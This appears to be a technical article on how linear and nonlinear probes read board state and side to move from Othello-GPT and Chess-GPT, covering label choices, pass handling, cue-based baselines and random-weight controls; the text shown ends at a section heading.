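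Positions with no legal moves are uncommon. *OLIVAW* (2021), which describes a self-taught Othello program, puts the average number of legal moves at about 10.

Othello-GPT's input does not mark passes, so when a player passes, two consecutive tokens come from the same player. To detect this, a network has to compute either that one player had no legal move, or that the latest disc flanks any discs only if it belongs to the player who also made the previous move. Both require the colours of the discs on the board, so counting moves is no longer enough to determine the side to move.

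Some evidence suggests that Othello-GPT handles passes. Garg ran the original network on 1,000 random games and found that it predicted a legal move at 99.94% of positions overall and 98.67% of positions after a pass. The error rate after a pass is still low, though it is more than 20 times the overall rate. When a pass is due, the player indicated by parity has no legal move, so a network that chose moves for that player could not predict a legal one.

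I would expect this result to overstate how well the network tracks the turn.

Passes tend to come late in the game, when few squares are empty, and Nanda and colleagues point out that each empty square is then more likely to be a legal move. They also found that from about move 30, the network often computes legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the board state, which suggests that it has shortcuts for the endgame. So a legal move after a pass is weaker evidence that the network represents the side to move than a correct reading of the turn from its activations.

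### What a score above parity is worth

Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose that 2% of the positions in a test set follow an odd number of passes. The parity rule is right everywhere else, so it scores 98%. A probe that scores 99% has recovered half of what remains:

$$\frac{0.99 - 0.98}{1 - 0.98} = 0.5$$

Even this doesn't show how well the probe does after a pass, because very different probes can have the same overall score.

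| | Turn and parity agree (98% of positions) | After an odd number of passes (2%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity rule | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Probe A | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Probe B | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Probe A gets the turn wrong at half of the positions where parity fails, which are those after an odd number of passes. Probe B is almost unaffected by passes, as one would hope if the network tracks the turn. The overall score cannot distinguish the two probes because turn and parity agree on the other 98% of the test set, so the accuracy after an odd number of passes is the number to report.

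A fairer test pairs each of these positions with a position from another game, with the same ply number but an even number of passes. Different players are to move in the two positions, but any rule based only on the ply number gives the same answer for both, so it scores 50%.

The probe's training set should contain such pairs too. If turn and parity agree in 98% of the training positions, the probe may mostly learn parity, even if the network also represents the true turn. A poor score after passes would then be a result of the training data.

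Side-to-move labels can be wrong when a player has to pass. Cao and colleagues explain that the board program written for Othello-GPT doesn't handle a pass as a separate step. If the player to move has no legal move, the program accepts a move by the opponent instead. A script that reads the player to move from such a program may therefore record the player who is about to pass. Defining the label as the player who will place the next disc avoids this.

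### Baldwin's turn probe

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin probed for whose turn it is because Othello players sometimes pass. Baldwin argued that the parity of the move count would determine the turn if players always alternated, but that passes give a network a reason to learn an explicit representation of it.

Baldwin trained a new network with the original design on 5 million random games, then fitted a linear probe to each layer using activations from 10,000 games. The probes classified positions as "Black to play" or "White to play" and quickly exceeded 99% accuracy.

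Baldwin reports neither the probe's accuracy after passes nor the parity rule's accuracy on the same games. The result is therefore consistent with a network that tracks passes perfectly, but it may be equally consistent with one that tracks only parity. If passes affected fewer than 1% of positions, the parity rule would also be more than 99% accurate. Baldwin does compare the board probes with the most common state of each square at each turn, reasoning that sequence length is probably easy to extract from the activations. The same argument applies even more strongly to the turn probe.

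The probe learned one direction for each player, and the two were nearly exact opposites. This is not additional evidence about the network, because each training step in a two-way classifier of this kind changes the two sets of weights by equal and opposite amounts. They would end up nearly opposite for almost any feature.

### Whether the input contained a pass token

Baldwin describes a network with a vocabulary of 61 tokens, one for each of the 60 playable squares and one for passing. The pass token could make the turn probe meaningless. If the transcripts contained a token for every pass, the side to move would alternate with every token throughout the game, and the parity of the sequence length would predict it with 100% accuracy, as in chess.

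The transcripts almost certainly contained no tokens for passes. Baldwin writes that the length of the input isn't enough to determine the side to move, because a pass leaves one colour placing two discs in a row. If passes had tokens, the length would be enough.

Other versions of the network support the same conclusion. The original vocabulary from Li and colleagues has no pass token. The version Cao and colleagues used has one, but none of the 990,623 games in their data contains it, and every game is exactly 60 plies long. The most likely explanation is therefore that Baldwin's network had an entry for passing that never appeared in its games. Anyone with the training data could confirm this by counting how often that token occurs.

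### Editing the turn

Baldwin also took positions where White was to move and added a large multiple of the "Black to play" direction to the network's activations after one layer. If later layers use this direction to decide whose discs are whose, the network should start predicting Black's legal moves.

After the edit, the network mostly predicted moves for the other player. In one example, with the edit after layer 1, its predictions were nearly perfect for that player, except that it gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. The board probes showed that this mistake arose in the middle layers. The board representation didn't change immediately after the edit, but over those layers the network rebuilt it with the colours reversed and got some squares wrong. An edit after layer 3, in a more complicated position, also led to a reasonably coherent board.

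Over many positions, edits after layer 1 worked consistently except in the first several moves, where they were particularly unsuccessful. Edits after later layers needed a larger constant. Baldwin's explanation is that the edit works by changing how the network computes the board, which is harder once the network has done much of that computation.

These edits are better evidence than the probe's accuracy because they show that the network uses the direction. They don't show whether the direction represents turn or parity. A network that used parity to decide which player owns each disc would also change its representation of the board when an edit reversed parity. Repeating the edits after an odd number of passes, with a direction fitted to pairs matched by ply number, would help distinguish the two.

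### Moves out of turn

Cao and colleagues instead treat moving out of turn as a type of rule violation. A move is of this type if the square is empty and a disc placed there would flank at least one disc for the opponent but none for the player to move. On the first move of the game, for example, Black has four legal squares, and four other squares would be legal only for White.

One experiment took positions from 800 random games and, at each one, compared the move actually played with three illegal substitutes: one on an occupied square, one out of turn, and one that failed to flank for some other reason. The sequences differed only in the last token, so they had the same ply number, and parity alone could not separate a legal move from an out-of-turn one. A classifier that separates them needs information about how the turn relates to the colours on the board.

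A linear probe on the activations after the sixth layer sorted the moves into the four classes with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The average F1 score across classes was 0.77. Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to identify, with an F1 score of 0.64, so the other three classes, including out-of-turn moves, averaged about 0.82.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without training a classifier on examples of them. They measured how far the activations moved from one ply to the next and compared that distance with the usual one at the same move number in legal games. Unusually short distances indicated all three types of violation, including out-of-turn moves, better than chance, but the distances for legal and illegal moves overlapped heavily.

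This is much better evidence than a turn probe whose accuracy can be matched using parity. It suggests that Othello-GPT combines the state of the board with something equivalent to the turn, but this could still be parity, because turn and parity agree at most of the positions tested. Cao and colleagues also skip every position where the player to move has to pass, which is sensible for defining illegal moves but removes some of the positions that would best distinguish turn from parity.

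### Remaining uses

Side to move is still useful for checking that the probing code works. A linear probe for it should score close to 100% on a chess network, and on Othello-GPT even before the first layer. A score near 50% probably means the activations and labels come from different positions, perhaps because only one of the two files was shuffled.

This check misses a common bug in which the labels are one ply late. Every label is then reversed, and the probe can fit the reversed labels just as well. Printing the labels for the first few moves of one game and comparing them with the moves by hand will catch the bug.

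Side to move also matters because other labels depend on it. A program needs the turn to decide whether the player to move is in check, whether that player is ahead in material, or, with player-relative labels, whether a disc is "mine" or "yours". After 50 moves of Othello there are 54 discs on the board, and a program that has the turn wrong mislabels all 54 of them.

Published descriptions often infer the side to move from the parity of the move number. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" as Black at odd timesteps and White at even ones, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* still used the same rule in May 2026. This rule reverses the labels after an odd number of passes. Cao and colleagues instead determine the turn by replaying each game through a board program, which is safer for any Othello data set.

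## Labelling pieces by colour or by player to move

A program can label an Othello disc by colour, as black or white, or relative to the player to move, as "mine" if it belongs to that player and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, but linear probes on Othello-GPT reached about 75% accuracy with colour labels and 99.6% with player-relative labels.

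### How new labels changed the Othello result

Li and colleagues labelled pieces by colour. Their linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, while the lowest error rate for nonlinear probes was 1.7%. For a second Othello-GPT, trained on championship games, the lowest error rates were 23.6% with linear probes and 9.4% with nonlinear probes. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

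That conclusion mattered outside Othello, because many interpretability researchers expect networks to store each feature as a direction in activation space, where a linear probe can find it. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from something simpler and linear, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

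Nanda noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, but to the opposite colours on even moves. If discs are labelled by player to move instead of colour, these are the same condition, with an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2.

Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes with player-relative labels, which reached 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the comparison on an 8-layer network that they had trained themselves. These are the best accuracies over all layers, for networks trained on random games:

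| Study | Linear probe, colour labels | Nonlinear probe, colour labels | Linear probe, player-relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 98.3% | not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | not tested | 99.5% |

Hazineh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label layer by layer. With player-relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth, while with colour labels it went from 75.7% to 74.9%. The network represented the board more accurately in later layers, but the results with colour labels did not show this.

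The first column of the corresponding table from Nanda and colleagues gives 62.2% for colour labels and 90.9% for player-relative ones, but the two rows appear to be one layer apart. The 90.9% must come from after the first layer, because before that layer a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. The 62.2% looks like a score from before the first layer.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with as few as one layer and one attention head. Even the smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Player-relative probes on the first layer did about equally well in networks with one, four and eight layers, so this representation doesn't need a deep network. They compared player-relative labels with colour labels only in the eight-layer network.

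### Why a weighted sum cannot recover colour

Take one occupied square. Let $s$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. If $c$ is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, then

$$c = s \cdot m$$

| To move | Owner of the disc | $s$ | $m$ | $c = s \cdot m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
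| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose a network stores $s$ and $m$ as two separate directions. A linear probe can then compute only $f = as + bm + d$, and it outputs "black" when $f$ is positive. Getting both black cases right requires $f$ to be positive in the first and fourth rows. Those two values add up to $2d$, so $d$ must be positive. But $f$ must also be negative in the second and third rows to get both white cases right, and those values add up to $2d$ too. So $d$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible for any choice of weights.

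A linear rule can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, $s + m - 1$ is positive only in the first row, so it is wrong only in the fourth. A linear probe can use the turn to shift its output, but to get all four cases right it would have to reverse the sign of the weight on $m$, and its weights are fixed.

A nonlinear probe has no such trouble, because

$$s \cdot m = |s + m| - 1$$

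and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. Nanda speculated that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues had learned to do something like this, combining "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour". Its 98.3% accuracy was therefore no evidence that the network itself stored the board nonlinearly.

### The 75% is not three cases out of four

The 75% in the table from Nanda and colleagues matches the three cases out of four only by coincidence, because that figure also covers empty squares, which a linear probe identifies easily under either labelling.

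Over a 60-move game, an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or about 47%. If the probe gets all of those right, an overall accuracy of 75% implies an accuracy on occupied squares of

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.47}{0.53} \approx 0.53$$

which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Three-quarters on the occupied squares would have produced about 87% overall. By the same calculation, the 79.6% from Li and colleagues corresponds to about 62% on occupied squares.

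The training method should also produce an accuracy near one half. Researchers fit these probes by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the four cases are equally common, neither $s$ nor $m$ is correlated with $c$, and the loss is lowest when the probe ignores both and gives each colour a probability of one half. Training therefore doesn't lead to the rule that gets three cases right. Real games are slightly uneven, because the player who has just moved tends to have more discs, so a probe can do a little better than half.

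### The labellings agree within one parity

If Black is to move in every position, then $s = 1$ and $c = m$, so "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs. If White is always to move, $c = -m$, and "black" means "yours". A probe trained on only one of these groups gets the same score with either labelling. The scores differ only when a researcher pools positions with different players to move.

There are two ways to avoid the problem. Nanda trained a probe on only odd or only even moves. It was nearly perfect on those moves and worked reasonably well on the others once its output was flipped. Baldwin (2024) used all the moves and changed each disc's label from its colour to whether it belonged to the player to move.

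The second method, a single pooled probe with player-relative labels, is the stronger test of how the network represents ownership because it can only succeed if the same direction means "mine" for both players. Two separate probes can use unrelated directions, so they would succeed even on a network that stored absolute colours. Nanda's transfer result is also evidence of a shared direction, since a direction learned on one side's turns works on the other's.

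It makes sense for a network to label discs by player, because the rules of Othello treat both players alike and the network can use one set of weights to find legal moves for either. A network that labelled discs by colour would have to learn the same rule twice and then select the right version. Hazineh and colleagues found, in every layer, attention heads that follow only one player's moves, which fits this explanation.

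Colour labels can cause the same problem in board-input models. In the input to AlphaZero and Leela, "my pawn on this square" is a single number. "White pawn on this square" depends on both that number and the side to move, so a linear probe trained on positions with either side to move could predict it poorly, even from the raw input.

### Chess-GPT's two sets of probes

For Chess-GPT, Karvonen trained two sets of 64 linear probes at each layer, one set for White's moves and the other for Black's. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at layer 12 of the 16-layer model and 99.1% at layer 6 of the 8-layer model. The F1 scores were at least 0.97 for every type of piece, whether it belonged to the player to move or the opponent.

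In an earlier blog post about the same project, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) explains that the probes for White read at the full stop before each White move, and the probes for Black read at the space before each Black move.

Karvonen describes these as "my piece / their piece" probes, but since each set covers only one side's turns, colour labels would have given the same 99.6%. The evidence that player-relative labels suit Chess-GPT better comes from a different result in the blog post. A linear probe with colour labels, trained on every move, was only 86% accurate, while the separate probes reached up to 99.2%. The post doesn't give the model or layer for the 86% figure, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

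The later work of Karvonen and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They read the model only before White's moves, because most of the interpretable dictionary entries they found depended on whose turn it was, as in "my king is pinned". In that data, an entry for "my knight on f3" could also be an entry for "white knight on f3".

### Reversed labels after an Othello pass

Nanda and colleagues use move parity to decide whose turn it is when they assign player-relative labels. After an odd number of passes, parity gives the wrong player, so every label is reversed. Colour labels avoid this problem because they don't depend on whose turn it is.

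Hazineh and colleagues state the pass rule in an appendix, but they also describe the network as playing White or Black according to the length of its input. The same appendix has White moving first, although Black moves first in Othello. That mistake alone would not affect a probe, because it would swap "mine" and "yours" in every position, and a probe can learn the swapped labels equally well. But when the player is inferred from input length, a pass swaps the labels in only some positions, which gives the probe contradictory examples.

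The published accuracies put a rough limit on how many test positions could be mislabelled. Suppose Othello-GPT tracks the true turn and 90% of the squares are occupied in a typical position after a pass. A probe that reads the board perfectly would then be marked wrong on about 90% of the squares in each mislabelled position. At 99.6% accuracy, the total error is only 0.4%, so fewer than one test position in 200 could have reversed labels.

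If reversed labels were more common than that, the network must be determining ownership by parity in at least some of those positions, so that its mistakes match those in the labels. To test this, a researcher could fit a probe on positions without passes and score it after an odd number of passes, using both sets of labels. If the network tracks the true turn, the probe should do well on the correct labels and get little more than the empty squares right on the parity labels. If it uses parity, the results should be the other way round. The probe's training data also matters, because passes tend to come late and, according to Karvonen's blog post, Nanda left out the last five moves of each game when training probes.

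### Colour labels that work in chess

The evidence is mixed on whether pooled colour labels do badly in chess as well. The product argument suggests they should, and Karvonen's 86% seems to confirm it, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, February 2026) uses pooled colour labels and reports accuracies comparable to Karvonen's and sometimes higher.

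Half of the 24 networks were trained both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear probe. Probes scored 98% to 100% on them, but this is poor evidence of what a network does when it only has to predict moves, because training rewarded these networks for storing colour in linear form.

For the other 12 networks, Balogh and Jelasity froze the weights before fitting the probe, as Karvonen did. Probe accuracy ranged from 82% to 97% and was higher for networks trained on more games. The closest match to Chess-GPT is a network trained on the same 16 million Lichess games.

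| | Karvonen, colour labels | Karvonen, one set of probes per side | Balogh and Jelasity, colour labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Characters | Characters | UCI, one token per square |
| Network | Not stated | 16 layers, 512-number vectors | 12 layers, 768-number vectors |
| Layer | Not stated | 12th | 12th, the last |
| Where the probe reads | Every move | Before one side's moves | The end of every move |
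| Probe training | Not stated | 10,000 games, five times over | 50,000 games, once |
| Accuracy over all squares | 86% | 99.6% | 97.0% |

In the closest comparison, colour labels gave an error rate of 3.0%, about seven times the 0.4% for Karvonen's best probes, so "comparable" overstates how similar the results are.

Empty squares also inflate the overall accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity report a second score, which counts only squares where there is a piece or the probe predicts one. It ranged from 56% to 93% for the frozen networks and was 92% for the Lichess one. They found that the probes got worse at identifying pieces as the game went on, but overall accuracy stayed high because more of the board was empty.

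Even so, 92% is far too high for a probe that has to guess colours. The probe may score this well partly because chess pieces never change colour and often stand on squares that indicate their colour. A piece on a2 is usually White's, so a probe can answer "white" there without knowing whose turn it is. But this helps every chess probe with colour labels, including the one that scored 86%, so it can't explain why the two results differ.

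A better explanation may be that the networks themselves differ. The derivation assumed that the "mine" direction is exactly the same whoever is to move. More generally, the part of the activations that concerns one occupied square can be written as

$$x = s\,u + m\,v + (s \cdot m)\,q$$

where $u$, $v$ and $q$ are directions. If $q$ is zero, a linear probe cannot recover the colour. If $q$ points in a direction of its own, even a small one, the probe can read the colour from it. An accurate colour probe therefore shows that $q$ exists, but not that colour is the main way the network stores the board. The networks in the 2026 study have longer vectors than Chess-GPT, which leaves more room for such a component, and they read moves in a different notation.

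Probe training could matter as well, because a small $q$ is harder to find than a large $v$ and an undertrained probe might miss it. That could account for some of Karvonen's 86%, but the post gives too few details to check. Balogh and Jelasity's choice of layer probably did not help, since they probed the last layer and Karvonen's board accuracy peaked well before it.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) gives similar evidence from another chess network, which has 12 layers and 768-number vectors and was trained on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation. Davis and colleagues fitted linear probes with colour labels to the last five tokens of each game, which include turns by both players. The probes did best at layers seven and eight, and they conclude that simple linear models can read the board reliably.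 When they used the probes' directions to remove a piece from the activations, the network mostly switched to moves that were legal without that piece.

Colour labels seem to work fairly well on chess networks of this kind, though the published results don't show whether player-relative labels would work better. Balogh and Jelasity compare their scores with Karvonen's, not with those of player-relative probes on their own networks. An experiment could test this with little compute by training both kinds of probe on the same network, layer, tokens and games, and counting only pieces that have left their starting squares.

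### Squares and colours as separate factors

A linear probe for the Othello board learns 192 separate directions, one for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares. Nothing in its design connects "mine on D3" with "mine on D6". In May 2026, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tested whether these directions could be built from a smaller set of parts.

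The tensor product probe learns one vector $r_i$ for each square and one vector $f_\ell$ for each label ("current player", "opponent" or "empty"). It also learns a linear map that turns the activations $x$ into a matrix $B(x)$. Its score for label $\ell$ on square $i$ is

$$r_i^{\top} B(x)\, f_\ell$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the probe was 99% accurate on Othello-GPT's seventh layer, using 56,582 weights instead of the linear probe's 98,304. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to about the same size with singular value decomposition, a standard method, its accuracy fell to 85%, so general compression doesn't explain the smaller probe's accuracy.

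Two numbers per label were enough because one axis separated empty squares from occupied ones and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's, and the probe used the same two axes across the whole board. The square vectors also reflected the board's layout, although the probe received no information about which squares were adjacent. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in two control experiments, one without Othello-GPT's activations and one with random boards.

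The reduction in weights is the informative part of the result. With 64 numbers per square, the probe can be just the linear probe in another form, so its accuracy at that size adds no information. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself multiplies square vectors by label vectors.

Davis and colleagues found a related pattern in chess. When a probe identified a piece's type and colour together, its weights were approximately the sum of the weights of two separate probes, one for type and one for colour. For example, the weights for "white knight on f3" were roughly those for "knight on f3" plus those for "white on f3".

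The products in the tensor product probe's formula involve its own learned vectors, and each score is still a weighted sum of the activations. Like an ordinary linear probe, the probe therefore cannot multiply the turn by the ownership of a disc, and Lee and colleagues trained it with player-relative labels.

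## Measuring what simple cues and untrained networks already predict

Linear probes with colour labels classify about 75% of Othello squares correctly. A predictor that doesn't use the network's activations, and simply labels each disc by who placed it, ignoring later flips, gets about 80%. A probe score of 75% is therefore no reason to think the network computes flips, though a score of 99% would be a very good reason.

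In October 2026, Garg published a procedure that quantifies this comparison. It needs little computing power, and the difficult part is deciding which cues count as simple.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor for a feature is the best possible score from a stated set of cues, without the model's activations. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between the two.

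For a numerical feature $T$ and a set of cues $O$, the floor is

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The numerator is the feature's average variance within groups of positions that have identical cues. If the feature's variance is 10 over all positions and averages 4 within these groups, the floor is an $R^2$ of 0.6. For a categorical feature, such as the state of an Othello square, the floor is instead the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in each group.

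Replacing $O$ with the full input gives the ceiling. For many targets nobody knows the ceiling, but for a board feature it is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board and leave nothing to vary. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is therefore

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.6 closes 56% of the gap between a floor of 0.1 and a perfect score of 1, but only 11% of the gap if the floor is 0.55. The word "floor" is slightly misleading, since a poor probe can score below it.

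Garg shows that headroom can vanish either because the cues already determine the target or because the full input doesn't reveal it. Only the first can happen with board features. Side to move in chess is the extreme case, because parity puts the floor at 1, which makes $U$ zero divided by zero.

### The procedure

1. Write down the cues before looking at any probe scores, and arrange them in nested sets, so that each set contains everything in the one before it. Someone who chooses the cues afterwards can easily pick the set that flatters the result.
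2. Divide the games, not the positions, into fitting, selection and test games. Garg used 60%, 20% and 20%.
3. Fit linear and nonlinear predictors to each cue set. Garg's were a linear model, a small neural network and two versions of gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.
4. Fit the probes to the network's activations, using the same positions and the same division of games.
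5. Pick the best predictor for each cue set and the best layer for each probe on the selection games, then score each of them once on the test games.
6. Compute $U$ for every cue set. For error bars, resample whole test games, not single positions.

The nonlinear predictors matter even when the cues are very simple. A linear model can only fit a straight line to the ply number, so it cannot predict a feature that alternates from one ply to the next. It is safer to also supply parity as a separate cue.

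### Three floors for the Othello board

Garg ran the Othello-GPT released by Li and colleagues on 1,000 games of random legal moves. Eight random positions from each game, with one row for each of the 64 squares, gave 512,000 rows. The probes exclude the 1.6% of rows from a game's last move because the network accepts at most 59 moves.

Each row is one square at one moment, and the cues describe only that square and the stage of the game. The floors below are accuracies. Always guessing "empty" would score 0.46.

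| Cue set | What it adds | Floor, colour labels | Floor, player-relative labels | Occupied squares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The move number and which square it is | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 and 0.40 |
| Recency | Whether one of the last four moves was on this square, and whose; the distance to the last move | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.47 and 0.47 |
| Placement | Whether anyone has ever played here, who, and how many moves ago | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 and 0.65 |

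The last column gives the colour-label figure before the player-relative one. It starts below one half because a predictor without information about which squares have discs often predicts "empty" for an occupied square.

The weakest baseline agrees with an earlier result. Nanda and colleagues found the most common state of each square at each move in 60,000 games, and always guessing that state was 61.8% accurate. Their guess uses the same information as Garg's position set.

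### Why the placement floor isolates flips

Let $p$ be $+1$ if the player to move placed a disc and $-1$ if the opponent did, and let $k$ be the number of times it has flipped since. Apart from the four starting discs, the disc's present owner is

$$m = p \cdot (-1)^k$$

The placement cues include $p$ and show which squares are empty. The only information they lack is whether $k$ is odd. A probe that beats this floor by a clear margin must therefore be getting information about flips from the activations. Beating the position floor would show much less, because a probe could do that even if the network only stored which squares have appeared in the transcript.

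The best predictor from these cues can learn from a disc's age and square how likely it is to have flipped, rather than assuming that no disc ever flips. A disc that has been on the board for 30 moves has had many more chances to flip than one placed on the previous move, and a disc in a corner can never flip.

The cues need to cover one square at a time. If the predictor were given how many moves ago each of the 60 playable squares was played, sorting the squares by that number would give the complete list of moves, and a strong enough predictor could replay the game from it. The floor would then be 1, leaving no room to improve on it.

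### The recovered shares

Garg prints the floors to two decimals. The third decimals below are the ones that reproduce the published shares.

| Probe | Accuracy | Placement floor | Headroom | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, colour labels | 0.892 | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0.45 |
| Linear, colour labels | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.196 | −0.30 |
| Linear, player-relative labels | 0.986 | 0.814 | 0.186 | 0.92 |

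For the nonlinear probe, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.892 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} = \frac{0.088}{0.196} \approx 0.45$$

The linear colour probe falls short of the floor by 0.059, which gives a share of −0.30. A negative share means that a simple summary of the moves predicts the labels better than this probe does. Part of the shortfall comes from comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear floor. The placement cues record who played relative to the player to move, so turning them into colours requires multiplying by the turn, which a linear predictor can't do. The best linear predictor on the same cues gets 0.762, and against that floor the linear probe's share is −0.07, so the probe does about as well as placement alone.

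The probe that recovers 45% probably misses most of the other 55% because it had too little training data, not because Othello-GPT fails to compute those flips. The player-relative probe recovers 92% from the same network and games, so the information is there. Garg fitted the probe for each square on only about 4,700 positions, far fewer than in the original work, and calls the resulting shares lower bounds. The best nonlinear probe from Li and colleagues reached 98.3% with colour labels, which would be a share of about 91% against Garg's floor, although the test games differ.

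The recovered share has another advantage over raw accuracy, which is that empty squares cancel out. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the squares are empty and both the probe and the floor get all of them right. If their accuracies on occupied squares are $a$ and $f$, then

$$U = \frac{[e + (1-e)a] - [e + (1-e)f]}{1 - [e + (1-e)f]} = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

and $e$ is gone. Squares that everyone gets right can raise an accuracy from 80% to 89% but cannot change the share. This holds only for the placement set, since the poorer cue sets don't identify the empty squares.

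Across the three cue sets, the nonlinear colour probe's share falls from 0.72 above the position floor to 0.68 above recency and 0.45 above placement, while the linear player-relative probe's share is 0.96, 0.96 and 0.92. A result is much more convincing if it hardly changes as the cues get richer than if it depends on which set the researcher chose.

### A matching set of cues for chess

Garg didn't test chess, so the sets below are a proposal. They follow the same plan, but for a network that reads standard chess notation, such as Chess-GPT. Each set includes everything in the sets above it. The example is the position after 1.e4 d5 2.exd5 Qxd5 3.Nc3 Qa5.

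| Cue set | In the example | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Even | Side to move, exactly |
| Ply number | 6 | How likely each piece is to be still at home |
| Counts of each notation sign, by side | White: one "x", one "N". Black: one "x", two "Q" | The total number of pieces, exactly; whether a side has castled |
| The last four moves | exd5, Qxd5, Nc3, Qa5 | Which squares pieces have just reached or left; a fresh "+" |
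| Each piece's last recorded destination and how long ago it got there, ignoring captures | White's e-pawn on d5, Black's d-pawn on d5, White's knight on c3, Black's queen on a5, the rest at home | Nearly the whole board |

The richest cue set serves the same purpose as the placement set in Othello. It describes the board as it would be if pieces moved but captured pieces were never removed. In the example, d5 is empty because White's pawn captured Black's pawn there, Black's queen captured White's pawn, and the queen then moved to a5. But d5 is still the last recorded square of both pawns, so the cues place both of them there. A predictor would have to work out the captures to know that the square is empty.

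Listing the destinations of all the pieces at once does not reveal the whole game, as it would in Othello, because each piece's earlier stops drop out of the list. The queen's visit to d5 has gone from the table's last row. (It is still among the last four moves here, but two moves later it won't be.)

This floor will be high. A predictor that gives each square to the latest piece recorded there makes mistakes only on squares with ghosts, and there can't be more ghosts than captures. After eight captures, it gets at least 56 of the 64 squares right. Karvonen's best probes for the 16-layer and 8-layer models score 0.996 and 0.991, which look nearly identical. But if the floor over a whole test set were 0.95, the probes would close 92% and 82% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

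Some details of the cues need to be decided in advance. "Nf3" doesn't show which knight moved, so the script that builds the cues has to replay the game to find out. The script also has to move the rook when a player castles and change the piece when a pawn promotes. These steps give the cues slightly more information than the text alone, which is the safer error because it raises the baseline and makes the probe look worse by comparison. For a network trained on UCI notation, which doesn't mark captures or checks, the counts could instead record how often each side has moved from or to each square.

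Not every feature needs all five sets. Material balance depends heavily on the capture signs, but for a pin, the last four moves are more likely to mislead.

### Untrained baselines

A floor measures only what someone could predict without the network. To measure how much of a probe's score comes from the network's design or from the probe's own ability to fit labels, researchers fit the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights.

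| Study | Target and probe | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Othello squares, linear | 34% to 37% | 99.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Othello squares, linear, colour labels | 71% to 73% | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Othello squares, nonlinear, colour labels | 74% to 75% | 98.3% |
| Karvonen, 16 layers | Chess squares, linear | 74.7% | 99.6% |
| Karvonen, 8 layers | Chess squares, linear | 75.0% | 99.1% |
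| Karvonen, 16 layers | Player rating, linear | 69.3% | 90.5% |
| Karvonen, 8 layers | Player rating, linear | 70.2% | 88.6% |

The Othello baselines differ widely, and the lower one, 35%, is hard to believe. About 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" would score higher. Picking one of the three labels at random would score about 33%, close to the reported figure. The probe most likely failed to fit, and comparing 99.6% with 35% makes the effect of training look larger than it is.

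The baseline from Li and colleagues makes much more sense. If a probe identifies every empty square and tosses a coin for the colour of the rest, it scores

$$0.47 + \frac{0.53}{2} \approx 0.735$$

and their best linear probe on random weights got 73.3%. So an untrained Othello-GPT seems to reveal which squares players have used and almost nothing about colour. A nonlinear probe adds only a point or two on random weights, compared with almost 19 points on the trained network. This is good evidence that the nonlinear probe wasn't simply computing the board by itself from whatever the activations contained.

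The 75% accuracy on chess squares has no baseline for comparison. Answering "blank" for every square would get at least half of them right, since there are never more than 32 pieces on the board. When the network has random weights, Karvonen's F1 scores are highest for blank squares (0.82) and kings (0.64 to 0.68), and lowest for bishops and knights (0.47 to 0.52). Kings mostly stay near their starting squares, while bishops and knights move early, so the pattern fits a probe that relies on the stage of the game. Fitting predictors that use only the ply number would test this in minutes.

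### The player-rating probe

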